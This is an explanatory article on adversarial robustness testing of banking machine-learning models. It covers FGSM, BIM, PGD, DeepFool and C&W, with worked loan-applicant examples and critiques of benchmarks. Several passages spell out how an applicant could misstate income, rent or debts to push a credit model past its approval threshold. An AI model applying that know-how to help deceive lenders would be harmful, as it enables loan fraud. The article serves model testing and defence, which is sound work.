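# Adversarial robustness testing of machine-learning models in banking

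## What it means to attack a bank's model

Adversarial robustness testing searches for small changes to a model's input that cause the model to make a wrong decision. Banks use machine-learning models to help decide on loans, payments and trades, and some of the people affected benefit when a model makes a mistake.

In this example with invented figures, a customer applies for a loan, a model estimates a 22% chance that she will default, and the bank declines her because it rejects everyone above 20%. She applies again, this time overstating her yearly income by €2,000 and her time in her current job by four months, and understating her rent by €40 a month. The estimate falls to 19.5% and the bank approves the loan. Her finances haven't changed, so she is as likely to repay as before. If she had really received a €2,000 raise, the lower estimate might have been correct, and there would have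 been no attack.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) starts from a customer of this kind and adds the condition that the altered form must still look credible to an expert. A loan officer checks income closely, so the attacker does better to leave income alone and alter fields that the officer ignores but the model uses, such as the number of pets in the paper's example.

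### The models and their inputs

The five kinds of bank model that come up in this field differ in their inputs and in how much of those inputs an outsider can control.

| Model | Output | Typical input | What an outsider can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Probability that a borrower defaults | Income, employment, loan amount and purpose, repayment history, credit-bureau records | Self-reported fields |
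| Payment fraud detection | Fraud score for each payment | Amount, merchant type, time, device, recent payment frequency | Most details of the payment itself |
| Money-laundering alerts | Ranking of accounts or transfers for an investigator | Weeks or months of transfers, counterparties, countries, cash deposits | Size, timing and route of transfers |
| Financial text classification | Label such as positive, neutral or negative | Headlines, company reports, social-media posts | Any text the outsider publishes |
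| Trading signals | Forecast of a price movement | Recent prices, volumes, waiting buy and sell orders | The outsider's own orders |

For credit, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates fields a borrower can influence, such as income, loan amount, purpose and term, from credit-bureau records, which a borrower cannot edit. In online lending, attackers can influence more of the information that lenders rely on. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) points out that many borrowers on peer-to-peer platforms, which match borrowers with lenders directly, have short credit histories, so the platforms rely on details that are hard to verify.

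Human specialists can hardly find meaningful patterns among millions of daily transactions, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, so models do the first sorting for payment fraud. With money-laundering models, it is also hard to establish that a decision was wrong, because a bank often never learns whether an account it reported was laundering money.

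### The terms of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model decides wrongly, while the alteration stays within a stated limit. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the usual formal version. Let $x$ be the original record, $y$ its true label and $f$ the model. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

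$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y.$$

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed in the model's scaled feature units. Scaling commonly means subtracting a feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If incomes in the bank's data have a standard deviation of €20,000, a budget of 0.1 lets the applicant misstate her income by up to €2,000. The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. Most tests on bank data use $p = \infty$, which caps the change to each feature separately, so the attacker can change every field by the full $\epsilon$ at once. Zeng and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.1, and *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) sets it at 0.05.

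This definition comes from work on images, where a small enough change doesn't affect the correct label. A picture of a cat with a few altered pixels still shows a cat. In a bank record, however, a small change can affect the correct label. As Dyrmishi and colleagues note, switching "employed" to "unemployed" alters one field but may turn a sound loan into a bad one, in which case a new decision is correct. A perturbed bank record must also follow the same rules as a real one, such as having a monthly instalment that matches the loan amount and interest rate.

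An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model. A poisoning attack interferes with training, for example when a fraud ring sends many harmless-looking payments through a bank so that the next version of the model classifies that pattern as legitimate. The applicant's attack is an evasion attack, as are the gradient methods that robustness tests use.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, they can only query the model or guess at it, often by training a substitute and hoping that inputs that fool it will also fool the original. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which features the model uses but not how it weighs them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) regards black-box attacks as more practical than white-box ones, and justifies white-box testing as a check against the worst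 case. It also reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A computer can easily send that many, but a bank would easily notice a thousand loan applications from one person.

A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong answer, and an untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong answer. When the only answers are approve and decline, the distinction matters across a whole test set, although it seems to make no difference for a single record. An untargeted attack pushes every record away from its true label, so it makes bad borrowers look good but also makes good borrowers look bad, which no applicant wants.

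A threat model combines these assumptions: what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. The assumptions have to be consistent with each other. Baviskar gives the attacker full access to the model's parameters, but names customers who game scorecards as a natural example, and those customers don't have that access. The resulting figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what customers will do.

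### Loss and gradient

The loss measures how wrong a model's output is for one record whose true outcome is known. Suppose the applicant will default. A common loss is then $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the default probability the model gave her. The loss is 1.514 at 22% and rises to 1.635 at 19.5%, because the lower prediction is further from the truth.

The gradient lists the slope of that loss for each input, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that field changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Its weights per standard deviation are −0.6 for income, −0.4 for time in the job and +0.5 for rent. For a borrower who will default, each slope equals $(p-1)$ times the weight, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default. This gives slopes of about +0.47, +0.31 and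 −0.39. Their signs show that an attacker can raise the loss by stating a higher income, a longer time in the job and a lower rent. Based on the sizes of the slopes, moving all three fields by 0.1 standard deviations in those directions should raise the loss by about 0.117, and the actual rise is 0.119.

A person could work this out by hand for a simple formula with three fields. In a neural network the slopes change from one record to the next, but software can compute them with the same routine used to train the network. Attack algorithms follow these slopes in one step or many.

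### Thresholds, accuracy and rare events

A model usually puts out a score, and the bank turns the score into an action by choosing a decision threshold. The right threshold depends on costs. If blocking an honest payment costs $c_{FP}$ and missing a fraud costs $c_{FN}$, blocking is worthwhile when the fraud probability exceeds $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$. With costs of €5 and €100, that is 4.8%. (Baviskar prints the fraction with the cost of a miss on top, which would put the threshold at 95%; the cost formula in the same paper leads to the version given here.)

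Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless for fraud. A widely used dataset that Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released covers two days of European card payments from September 2013. It contains 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, or 0.17%. A model that calls every payment legitimate is 99.83% accurate on this dataset but catches no fraud. A hypothetical model that catches 400 of the frauds and raises 600 false alarms is less accurate, at 99.76%. If an attacker disguised those 400 frauds, the second model would catch no fraud either, yet its accuracy would fall by only 0.14 percentage points, to 99.62%.

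Two other measures don't depend on the threshold and instead measure how well the scores rank payments. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of frauds caught (400 of 492, or 81%), precision is the share of alarms that are real (400 of 1,000, or 40%), and PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the fraud rate, here 0.0017. Robust AUC and robust PR-AUC are the same measures computed on attacked inputs. In Baviskar's credit data, an iterative gradient attack lowers AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. Part of that drop comes from good borrowers who were made to look riskier, because the attack was untargeted.

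The case for PR-AUC is that AUC can be high even when most alarms are false. If the false alarms in the example rise from 600 to 6,000, the model still blocks only 2.1% of honest payments, but its precision drops from 40% to 6%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) similarly argues that readers of the ROC curve misjudge a model when positives are rare.

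McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the rarity of a class is not a reason to prefer PR-AUC to AUC. They prove that correcting any ranking mistake improves AUC by the same amount, whereas PR-AUC improves more when the mistake is near the top of the list. The choice should then depend on how the bank uses the scores. PR-AUC suits a fraud team that can review only the few hundred highest-scoring payments a day. A lender that has to treat several groups of borrowers fairly has reason to be cautious, because PR-AUC can favour improvements in whichever group defaults more often.

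*Resolving power* (2023) warns that PR-AUC also varies a lot when positives are few. Zeng and colleagues keep a tenth of the card dataset and test on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten frauds in the test set. Their neural network's PR-AUC before any attack is 0.683, with a standard deviation of 0.189 across three runs, so a modest drop under attack would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

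A bank needs its scores to be calibrated as well as correctly ranked, meaning that predicted rates should match actual ones. Of the loans that a model gives a 10% chance of default, about one in ten should default. Halving every probability from a calibrated model would leave the ranking, and therefore AUC and PR-AUC, unchanged, but the bank would expect only half its actual losses. In Baviskar's test, the average gap between predicted and observed rates grew from 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points under attack.

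### Stress tests, drift checks and random noise

Adversarial testing differs from several tests that banks already run. An economic stress test, for example, applies a scenario such as a deep recession to a whole portfolio and estimates the losses. Borrowers in that scenario really are less able to pay, so the model should raise their default probabilities. In an adversarial test, the borrower's true position stays fixed and only the record changes. Zeng and colleagues call their unconstrained attack a "stress test", and Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend "multi-attack stress testing" for credit models, but neither term refers to a recession scenario.

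A data-drift check compares this month's inputs or scores with those from an earlier period. A common measure is the population stability index, $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\ln(p_k/q_k)$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of records in each band before and after. The index detects broad shifts in the customer base. If each band holds a tenth of 10,000 records, moving one false application from one band to the next adds about 0.0000002 to the index, far below 0.1, a customary threshold for a first alarm.

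Random noise is the closest thing to an attack, but it is less likely to change the model's decision. If each of the applicant's three fields moves up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight equally likely combinations takes her below the 20% line. The gap widens with more fields. Across 100 fields of equal weight, a deliberate attack adds up 100 pushes in the same direction, while random pushes mostly cancel and typically leave a net effect of about ten pushes. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against an attack that changes each field by the same amount.

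Niewzwaag and colleagues tested gradient attacks and salt-and-pepper noise, which overwrites random fields with extreme values, on Lending Club loans. Training on gradient attacks protected their models well against other gradient attacks but only weakly against the noise. They count the noise as an attack, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues exclude purely random methods from their review of the field. The narrower usage is clearer. Noise tests are useful for typing errors and faulty data feeds, but only an adversarial test searches for the most damaging change within a set limit, and failing to find a damaging change does not prove that none exists.

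### From spam filters to loan records

Researchers studied attacks on machine-learning models before the well-known work on image recognition. NIST traces early instances to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on fooling spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", and Biggio and colleagues independently used gradients to construct such inputs, and the results on photographs drew most later research towards images. In 2019 Ballet and colleagues, a group from the insurer AXA and three research institutions, presented their loan-applicant attack on tables of customer data at a workshop on financial services. They knew of no earlier method made for tables, and Dyrmishi and colleagues also credit them with first drawing attention to the problem. The claim is best read narrowly, since spam filters also work on lists of features.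 The 2019 attack changed the model's decision for roughly 95% of test records on three credit datasets and 86% on a fourth, but the group had dropped every field with unordered categories, such as loan purpose, and treated whole-number fields as continuous. By 2025 Dyrmishi and colleagues had found 53 studies of attacks on tabular models, across finance, network security and other fields.

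## How FGSM, BIM and PGD compute a perturbation

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) use the gradient of a model's loss to change a record so that the loss increases. FGSM takes one large step, while BIM and PGD take many small ones. Unlike BIM, PGD usually starts from a random point near the record. For all three methods, the tester needs access to the model's gradient and sets the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, in advance.

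The attacks look for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the notation of *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), that change is

$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \ell(f(x+\delta), y)$$

where $\delta$ lists the change to each feature, $\ell$ is the loss, and $f$ now stands for the model's predicted probability instead of its final decision. Logistic regression has an exact solution. A neural network usually has none that a tester can compute in reasonable time, so an attack returns the most damaging change it found.

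### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM in 2015. It computes the gradient once and moves every feature by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

The sign function maps a positive slope to +1, a negative slope to −1 and a zero slope to 0. It discards the sizes of the slopes because an L∞ limit ($p=\infty$) gives each feature its own allowance. If $g_j$ is the slope for feature $j$, small changes $\delta_j$ raise the loss by about $\sum_j g_j \delta_j$. Moving one feature less doesn't free up any allowance for another, so this sum is largest when every feature moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its slope. FGSM therefore changes a feature that barely affects the score as much as the most important one.

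A second invented loan applicant has four features, each scaled so that 0 is the lowest value in the bank's data and 1 is the highest. A budget of 0.1 now allows a change of a tenth of a feature's full range, which is usually much more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The model is a logistic regression with an intercept of −1.5, and the bank declines anyone whose default probability is 0.5 or more.

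| Feature | Weight | Value | Slope of the loss | Value after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | −2.0 | 0.30 | +0.72 | 0.40 |
| Stated rent | +1.5 | 0.55 | −0.54 | 0.45 |
| Stated debts to other lenders | +1.2 | 0.70 | −0.43 | 0.60 |
| Share of credit limits in use (credit bureau) | +2.5 | 0.40 | −0.91 | 0.30 |

The score before the attack is

$$z = -1.5 - 2.0(0.30) + 1.5(0.55) + 1.2(0.70) + 2.5(0.40) = 0.565$$

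which corresponds to a default probability of 0.638, so the bank declines her. Suppose she will in fact default. As in the earlier example, each slope is then $(p-1)$ times the weight. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM raises her income by 0.1 and lowers the other three features by 0.1. The score falls by 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 2.5) = 0.72, to −0.155. Her default probability is now 0.461, and the bank approves the loan.

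She can't edit the credit-bureau field, however. If the tester freezes it, the score falls by only 0.47 and the probability falls only to 0.524, so the bank still declines her. She would need a budget slightly above 0.12 to get approved by changing only the other three features. Testers freeze features with a mutability mask, which sets the step to zero for every field outside the attacker's control.

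Because the attack is untargeted, the label determines its direction. If the tester had labelled her as someone who will repay, all four features would move the other way, and the probability would be 0.783. To simulate applicants seeking approval, a tester should select declined applicants and set $y$ to "default" for all of them, so that every step pushes towards approval.

### Many small steps: BIM

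BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size, $\alpha$, and recomputes the gradient each time. It starts from the original record, $x^{(0)} = x$, and updates it as follows:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Clipping puts any feature that has moved too far back at the edge of its allowance, so feature $j$ always stays between $x_j - \epsilon$ and $x_j + \epsilon$. Data on a 0–1 scale needs a second clip at 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.025$ and all four features free to change, the applicant's record moves like this:

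| Step | Income | Rent | Debts | Credit in use | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.550 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.525 | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.551 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.506 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.461 |

A fifth step would raise income to 0.425, and clipping would return it to 0.400. BIM has computed four gradients, one per step, to reach the same point that FGSM reached with one.

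### A random start: PGD

PGD, from Madry and colleagues, adds a random starting point. *Torchattacks* (2020), a description of a software library for running attacks, gives the version for an L∞ limit, in which the attack first adds a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each feature. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Pick a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
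3. Move each feature by $\alpha$ in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Project the result back onto the allowed set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the set number of steps is complete.
6. Start again from a new random point as many times as the computing budget allows, and keep the result with the highest loss.

Projection moves a point that lies outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ limit the allowed set is a box, so projection can treat each feature separately, moving any out-of-range value back to the nearest limit. BIM's clipping does the same thing, so BIM already projects, and the practical difference between BIM and PGD is the random start. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents another attack library, notes that PGD's inventors regard BIM as essentially the same method. Users of that library can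 switch off the random start, which makes a "PGD" test a BIM test. A test report should therefore list the budget, step size, number of steps and restarts, and whether the start was random.

Clipping and projection differ under other distance measures. An L2 limit, for example, caps the straight-line length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$, so the allowed set is a ball. PGD then steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the total change becomes too long, the projection shrinks all its components by the same factor.

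A random start can also leave an attack with too few steps to succeed. Suppose the applicant's attack starts at (0.24, 0.58, 0.62, 0.45), where her default probability is 0.681, higher than before. Four steps of 0.025 lower it only to 0.534, and the bank still declines her. After seven steps, all four features have reached the same limits as under FGSM and BIM, and the probability is 0.461. In the worst case, a feature starts at the opposite limit and must move $2\epsilon$, so the number of steps times $\alpha$ must be at least $2\epsilon$ to guarantee that every feature can reach its limit.

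### When iteration matters

On a linear model, FGSM, BIM and PGD produce the same perturbation, given enough steps, because the signs of the loss's slopes never change. In logistic regression, for an example whose true class is 1, the slope for each feature is $(p-1)$ times a fixed weight $w_j$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class. The slopes get steeper as the prediction gets worse, but $p-1$ is always negative, so the worst point within the budget is always the same corner of the allowed box. The lowest score an attacker can reach is $z - \epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, where $z$ is the original score and $\epsilon$ is the most each feature can change. A bank can calculate this directly, without running an attack, as long as the features can take any value within the budget.

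In a neural network the signs can change along the way. Suppose that, near one applicant, a network's score depends on the change $u$ in her stated income as

$$z(u) = 0.3 - 8u + 16\max(0,\, u - 0.05)$$

The last term is typical of a common type of network unit, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. The score falls until $u$ reaches 0.05 and then rises. Because the score is falling at $u = 0$, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves all the way to $u = 0.1$, where the score is back at 0.3. Her default probability is 0.574 before and after the attack, so the bank declines her both times. BIM with steps of 0.02 reaches 0.04 and then 0.06, where the slope has reversed, so it alternates between these two points. At both points the probability is 0.495 and the bank approves the loan.

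BIM would fail here with a step size of 0.1, because it would jump between $u=0$ and $u=0.1$ forever. Step size can therefore decide whether an attack succeeds, and CAPGD, a version of PGD for tables, adjusts it during the attack. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) proposes drawing the step size at random, arguing that iterative attacks without restarts explore too little and depend heavily on the chosen step size. This version outperformed ordinary PGD on two image datasets with no extra computation, but the paper didn't test it on tables.

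Restarts help when the loss has several separate peaks. Suppose the same network has also learned, from a few odd training records, to give a much lower score when stated income drops by more than 0.04:

$$z(u) = 0.3 - 8u + 16\max(0,\, u-0.05) - 30\max(0,\, -u-0.04)$$

At $u=-0.1$ the default probability is 0.332. BIM never reaches this point because it starts at $u=0$, where the slope leads it the other way. PGD starts at a random point, which has a 30% chance of being below −0.04, and from there small steps lead to −0.1. With five independent starts, the chance that at least one gets there is about 83%. If the bank's cut-off were 0.4, a tester using only BIM would conclude that the applicant can't get approved, while PGD with five starts would usually show that she can.

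*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that random restarts improve most attacks, especially on models trained for robustness. However, five starts of ten steps need 50 gradients per record, compared with one for FGSM. For a logistic regression, the 49 extra gradients would not improve the attack.

### How far away is the boundary?

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) address a different question. FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the most damage. The other two fix the outcome, a changed decision, and look for the smallest change that produces it:

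$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta) \ne y$$

Here $f$ is the decision again. DeepFool treats the model as linear near the record and calculates the shortest route to the decision boundary, where the model is undecided. It moves there, computes a new linear approximation and repeats until the decision changes. For a model that really is linear, one calculation is enough:

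$$\delta = -\frac{z}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

For the applicant in the table, DeepFool gives a change of (+0.081, −0.061, −0.049, −0.101) when all four features are free to change. This change has a length of 0.151, compared with 0.2 for the FGSM change, because DeepFool changes important features more and unimportant ones less. It brings her probability to exactly 0.5, so software adds a small overshoot, commonly 2%, to move her across the decision boundary. Although the change is shorter overall than the FGSM change, it would exceed the earlier test's limit of 0.1 per feature, because the fourth feature changes by 0.101.

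C&W combines size and outcome in one formula and minimises their sum:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(s_y(x') - \max_{i\ne y} s_i(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The $s_i$ are the model's scores for each possible answer. For a declined applicant, $g$ measures how far the score for "default" exceeds the score for "repay". The setting $\kappa$ determines the margin by which the wrong answer must win, and at $\kappa=0$ there is no benefit in widening that margin once the decision has changed. If the constant $c$ is too small, the minimisation leaves the record almost unchanged, and if it is too large, the attack makes bigger changes than it needs. C&W therefore repeats the minimisation with different values of $c$ to find a suitable one.

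If a tester knew every record's exact minimum distance to the decision boundary, measured in the same norm as the budget $\epsilon$, the share of records within $\epsilon$ of the boundary would give the attack's success rate at every budget. This applicant's minimum L∞ distance is 0.078, or 0.120 with the bureau field frozen. For neural networks, these attacks find only upper bounds on the distance, because a smaller perturbation may also cross the boundary.

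### TabAttackBench

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) compared the five attacks on eleven tabular datasets. They attacked logistic regression, a small neural network with two hidden layers, and two transformers for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. A transformer is a neural network that learns how strongly each input should influence the processing of the others. They scaled numerical features to 0–1 and one-hot encoded the categories, giving each its own column of 0s and 1s. They trained on 70% of each dataset and attacked a separate 20%. BIM and PGD took ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, with budgets from 0.01 to 1.0. Random noise served as a baseline.

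The benchmark lists two datasets under finance, but neither contains loans. Adult contains US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, and house_16H contains housing data. The introduction uses a German loan record as an example. A change described there as minor raises the loan from 2,384 to 4,606 marks and turns a prediction of "no default" into "default". A borrower has no reason to make that change, and it nearly doubles the loan that the model is supposed to assess.

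The table below gives success rates at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the budget at which the L∞ attacks most often stopped improving. The errors before the attack come from the accuracy that He and colleagues report for each model.

| Dataset and model | Wrong before attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 16.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adult, small neural network | 16.6% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.1% |
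| Adult, TabTransformer | 16.7% | 43.1% | 50.3% | 60.7% |
| Adult, FT-Transformer | 20.1% | 89.7% | 91.5% | 86.9% |
| house_16H, logistic regression | 29.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| house_16H, small neural network | 14.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| house_16H, TabTransformer | 17.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| house_16H, FT-Transformer | 15.3% | 84.8% | 73.6% | 82.4% |

A budget of 0.3 is very large. If loans in a bank's data range from €1,000 to €40,000, it allows an attack to change a loan amount by up to €11,700. The success rates also seem to include records that the model got wrong before the attack. On another dataset, C&W made no measurable change to the records but still has a "success rate" of 19.25%, which is exactly the logistic regression's error rate without an attack. On Adult, more than half of BIM's 29.9% success rate against the small neural network may therefore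 come from records the network already got wrong.

The logistic regression results match the theory. FGSM and BIM have identical success rates on both datasets, and PGD's is slightly lower on house_16H. Ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ cover a total distance of $\epsilon$, but PGD needs $2\epsilon$ to guarantee reaching the worst corner from a random start. PGD's average change on house_16H is also smaller than BIM's (0.914 compared with 0.954), as expected if some features stopped short of their limit.

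More steps didn't always help against the neural networks. BIM beat FGSM by seven percentage points against TabTransformer on the Adult dataset, but trailed it by eleven against FT-Transformer on house_16H. BIM could have found the same point as FGSM, so its lower figure reflects a poor search rather than a model that resists iterative attacks. He et al. saw the same problem at larger budgets. On a particle physics dataset, BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew, even though a larger budget can't make a model safer, because it still allows every smaller change.

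He and colleagues traced the drop in success rates to steps that were too long. Reducing the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20 restored the high rates. (The step size of 0.2 conflicts with the $\epsilon/10$ in their description of the setup, which would be at most 0.1.) They also suggest that a record may cross the boundary and then cross back, as happened with FGSM in the income example. A low success rate can therefore come from the attack's settings, so a tester has to check that the attack was strong enough before concluding that the model is robust.

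He and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than the two simpler models on datasets with categories, especially Adult. Their results at $\epsilon=0.3$ are less clear, since BIM succeeded against the FT-Transformer on Adult three times as often as against the small neural network.

### Success and visibility

The benchmark also measures how noticeable the changes are, in four ways:

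- Proximity is the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and the altered record.
- Sparsity is the share of features that the attack changed.
- Deviation is the share of altered records that look like outliers, judged by a distance that takes account of how features normally vary together.
- Sensitivity adds up the changes to numerical features after dividing each by the feature's standard deviation, so a change counts for more in a feature that normally varies little.

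On all four measures, a lower value means a less noticeable perturbation. Comparing BIM and DeepFool is useful for logistic regression on house_16H, because both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of records.

| Measure | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Proximity | 0.954 | 0.328 |
| Sparsity | 89.7% | 60.2% |
| Deviation | 100% | 74.2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.377 | 0.221 |

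BIM used its full perturbation budget even on records close to the decision boundary, and every record it altered became an outlier. DeepFool stopped once the decision changed, but most of the records it altered were outliers too. A bank that screens applications for unusual combinations of values might therefore catch many of the records altered by each method.

C&W usually made the smallest changes but often failed to change the decision. Against the logistic regression model trained on the Adult dataset, it succeeded on 20% of records, compared with 83% for DeepFool and nearly all for BIM. The model was clearly easy to fool, so C&W's low success rate is little evidence of robustness. According to He and colleagues' preprint, each round of C&W had only ten optimisation steps, which may have been too few.

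Across the whole benchmark, He and colleagues describe a trade-off between success and subtlety for every attack except DeepFool. They combine the four measures into one score, which rises with the success rate for BIM (a correlation of 0.47) and PGD (0.39) but falls for DeepFool (−0.21). These correlations are modest, and random noise has a higher one (0.49) than any of the attacks. Some of the pattern probably comes from differences between datasets and models, so a more successful attack on a particular credit model may not be easier to spot.

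Categorical columns also make the comparison harder. In the Adult dataset, 99 of the 105 columns encode categories such as occupation. FGSM and BIM changed about five columns per record when attacking the small neural network, almost all numerical. They changed about 45 when attacking logistic regression, so most of those must have been category columns. Part of the gap between 30% and 100% success may therefore come from records with invalid category values, such as 0.3 in the column for a second occupation.

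PGD changed about half of the category columns on every model. He et al. say its projection step can handle categories, but their formula gives BIM the same projection. PGD's random start is a simpler explanation. It adds noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to columns that mostly contain 0, and clipping at 0 then sets the negative values back to 0. The other half of the columns keep a meaningless positive value unless the gradient later moves them. Such noise in half of 99 columns has a typical length of about 1.2, which would account for most of PGD's average change of 1.33 against the small neural network. BIM's average change against the same network was 0.63.

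## Keeping a perturbed record valid

FGSM, BIM and PGD treat every column of a record as a number that can move a little in either direction. But a bank record describes a loan or a payment, and many combinations of values can't occur in a real one. An attack that ignores this may fool the model with records that the bank's software would reject before the model scored them.

### What PGD does to a loan record

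A loan with equal monthly instalments follows a fixed formula. If $L$ is the amount, $r$ the monthly interest rate and $n$ the number of months, the instalment is

$$I = L\,\frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n-1}$$

For $12,000 at 13.33% a year over 36 months, $r$ is 0.1333/12, or about 0.0111, and $(1+r)^{36}$ is about 1.488. The instalment is about $406 a month.

Suppose PGD attacks this loan with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations per field and moves every field by the full budget. In this invented dataset, the standard deviations are $9,000 for the amount, 5 percentage points for the rate, 10 months for the term, $260 for the instalment, 5 for the number of open credit accounts and 12 for the number of accounts ever opened.

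| Field | Before | After PGD | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $12,000 | $11,100 | None |
| Yearly interest rate | 13.33% | 12.83% | The lender sets the rate |
| Term | 36 months | 37 months | The lender offers only 36 or 60 months |
| Monthly instalment | $406 | $380 | The new amount, rate and term imply $365 |
| Open credit accounts | 11 | 11.5 | Not a whole number |
| Credit accounts ever opened | 12 | 10.8 | Not a whole number, and lower than the number still open |

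Categories cause a similar problem in payment records. One-hot encoding might store a Visa card as 1 in the Visa column and 0 in the Mastercard column. PGD can turn these into 0.9 and 0.1, which would describe a card that is part Visa and part Mastercard.

In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) tested attacks on a neural network using data from the US online lender Lending Club. Plain PGD changed the network's decision on 22.2% of the loans they attacked, but none of the altered records was valid. They then passed PGD's results to a mathematical solver, which searched for a valid record nearby. The solver found one for only 2.4% of the loans, and the network classified all of those correctly, which shows that correcting a record after the attack can undo the attack.

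### Rules and control

The rules for a valid record fall into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | Example | Simple repair |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Income can't be negative | Move the value to the nearest limit |
| Type | The number of open accounts is a whole number | Round |
| One-hot category | Exactly one card network has the value 1 | Set the largest value to 1 and the others to 0 |
| Relation between features | The instalment matches the amount, rate and term | Recalculate one field from the others |

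Relations between features are the hardest constraints to satisfy, especially equations. If an attack changes a loan's amount, interest rate and instalment separately, the three will almost never be consistent. For the Lending Club data, *A Unified Framework* lists ten relations, seven of them non-linear, among 47 features, and gives upper and lower limits for each feature. These limits are loose because they are the most extreme values in the training data, and a record can satisfy every rule and still look strange to a loan officer.

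A valid record may still be one the attacker can't produce. For example, a lower interest rate with a matching instalment is valid, but an applicant can't enter it into the lender's system. Testers therefore use a mutability mask to freeze the fields an attacker can't change, as with the credit-bureau field in the four-feature example. They have to judge which fields to freeze, and papers differ. *A Unified Framework* freezes the 19 features that Lending Club controls, and Zeng and colleagues also freeze credit-bureau records.

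### Weighting features by how conspicuous they are

Ballet and colleagues' loan-applicant attack, LowProFool, deals with a different kind of implausibility. It tries to keep changes away from the fields that a loan officer would check. The attack minimises

$$\ell(f(x+\delta), t) + \lambda\,\|v \odot \delta\|_2$$

where $t$ is the answer the attacker wants, $v$ gives each feature a weight for how closely an expert would look at it, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists feature by feature. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much an inconspicuous change matters compared with a successful one. If income has a weight of 0.6 and the number of pets has a weight of 0.1, a change to income costs six times as much as an equal change to the number of pets.

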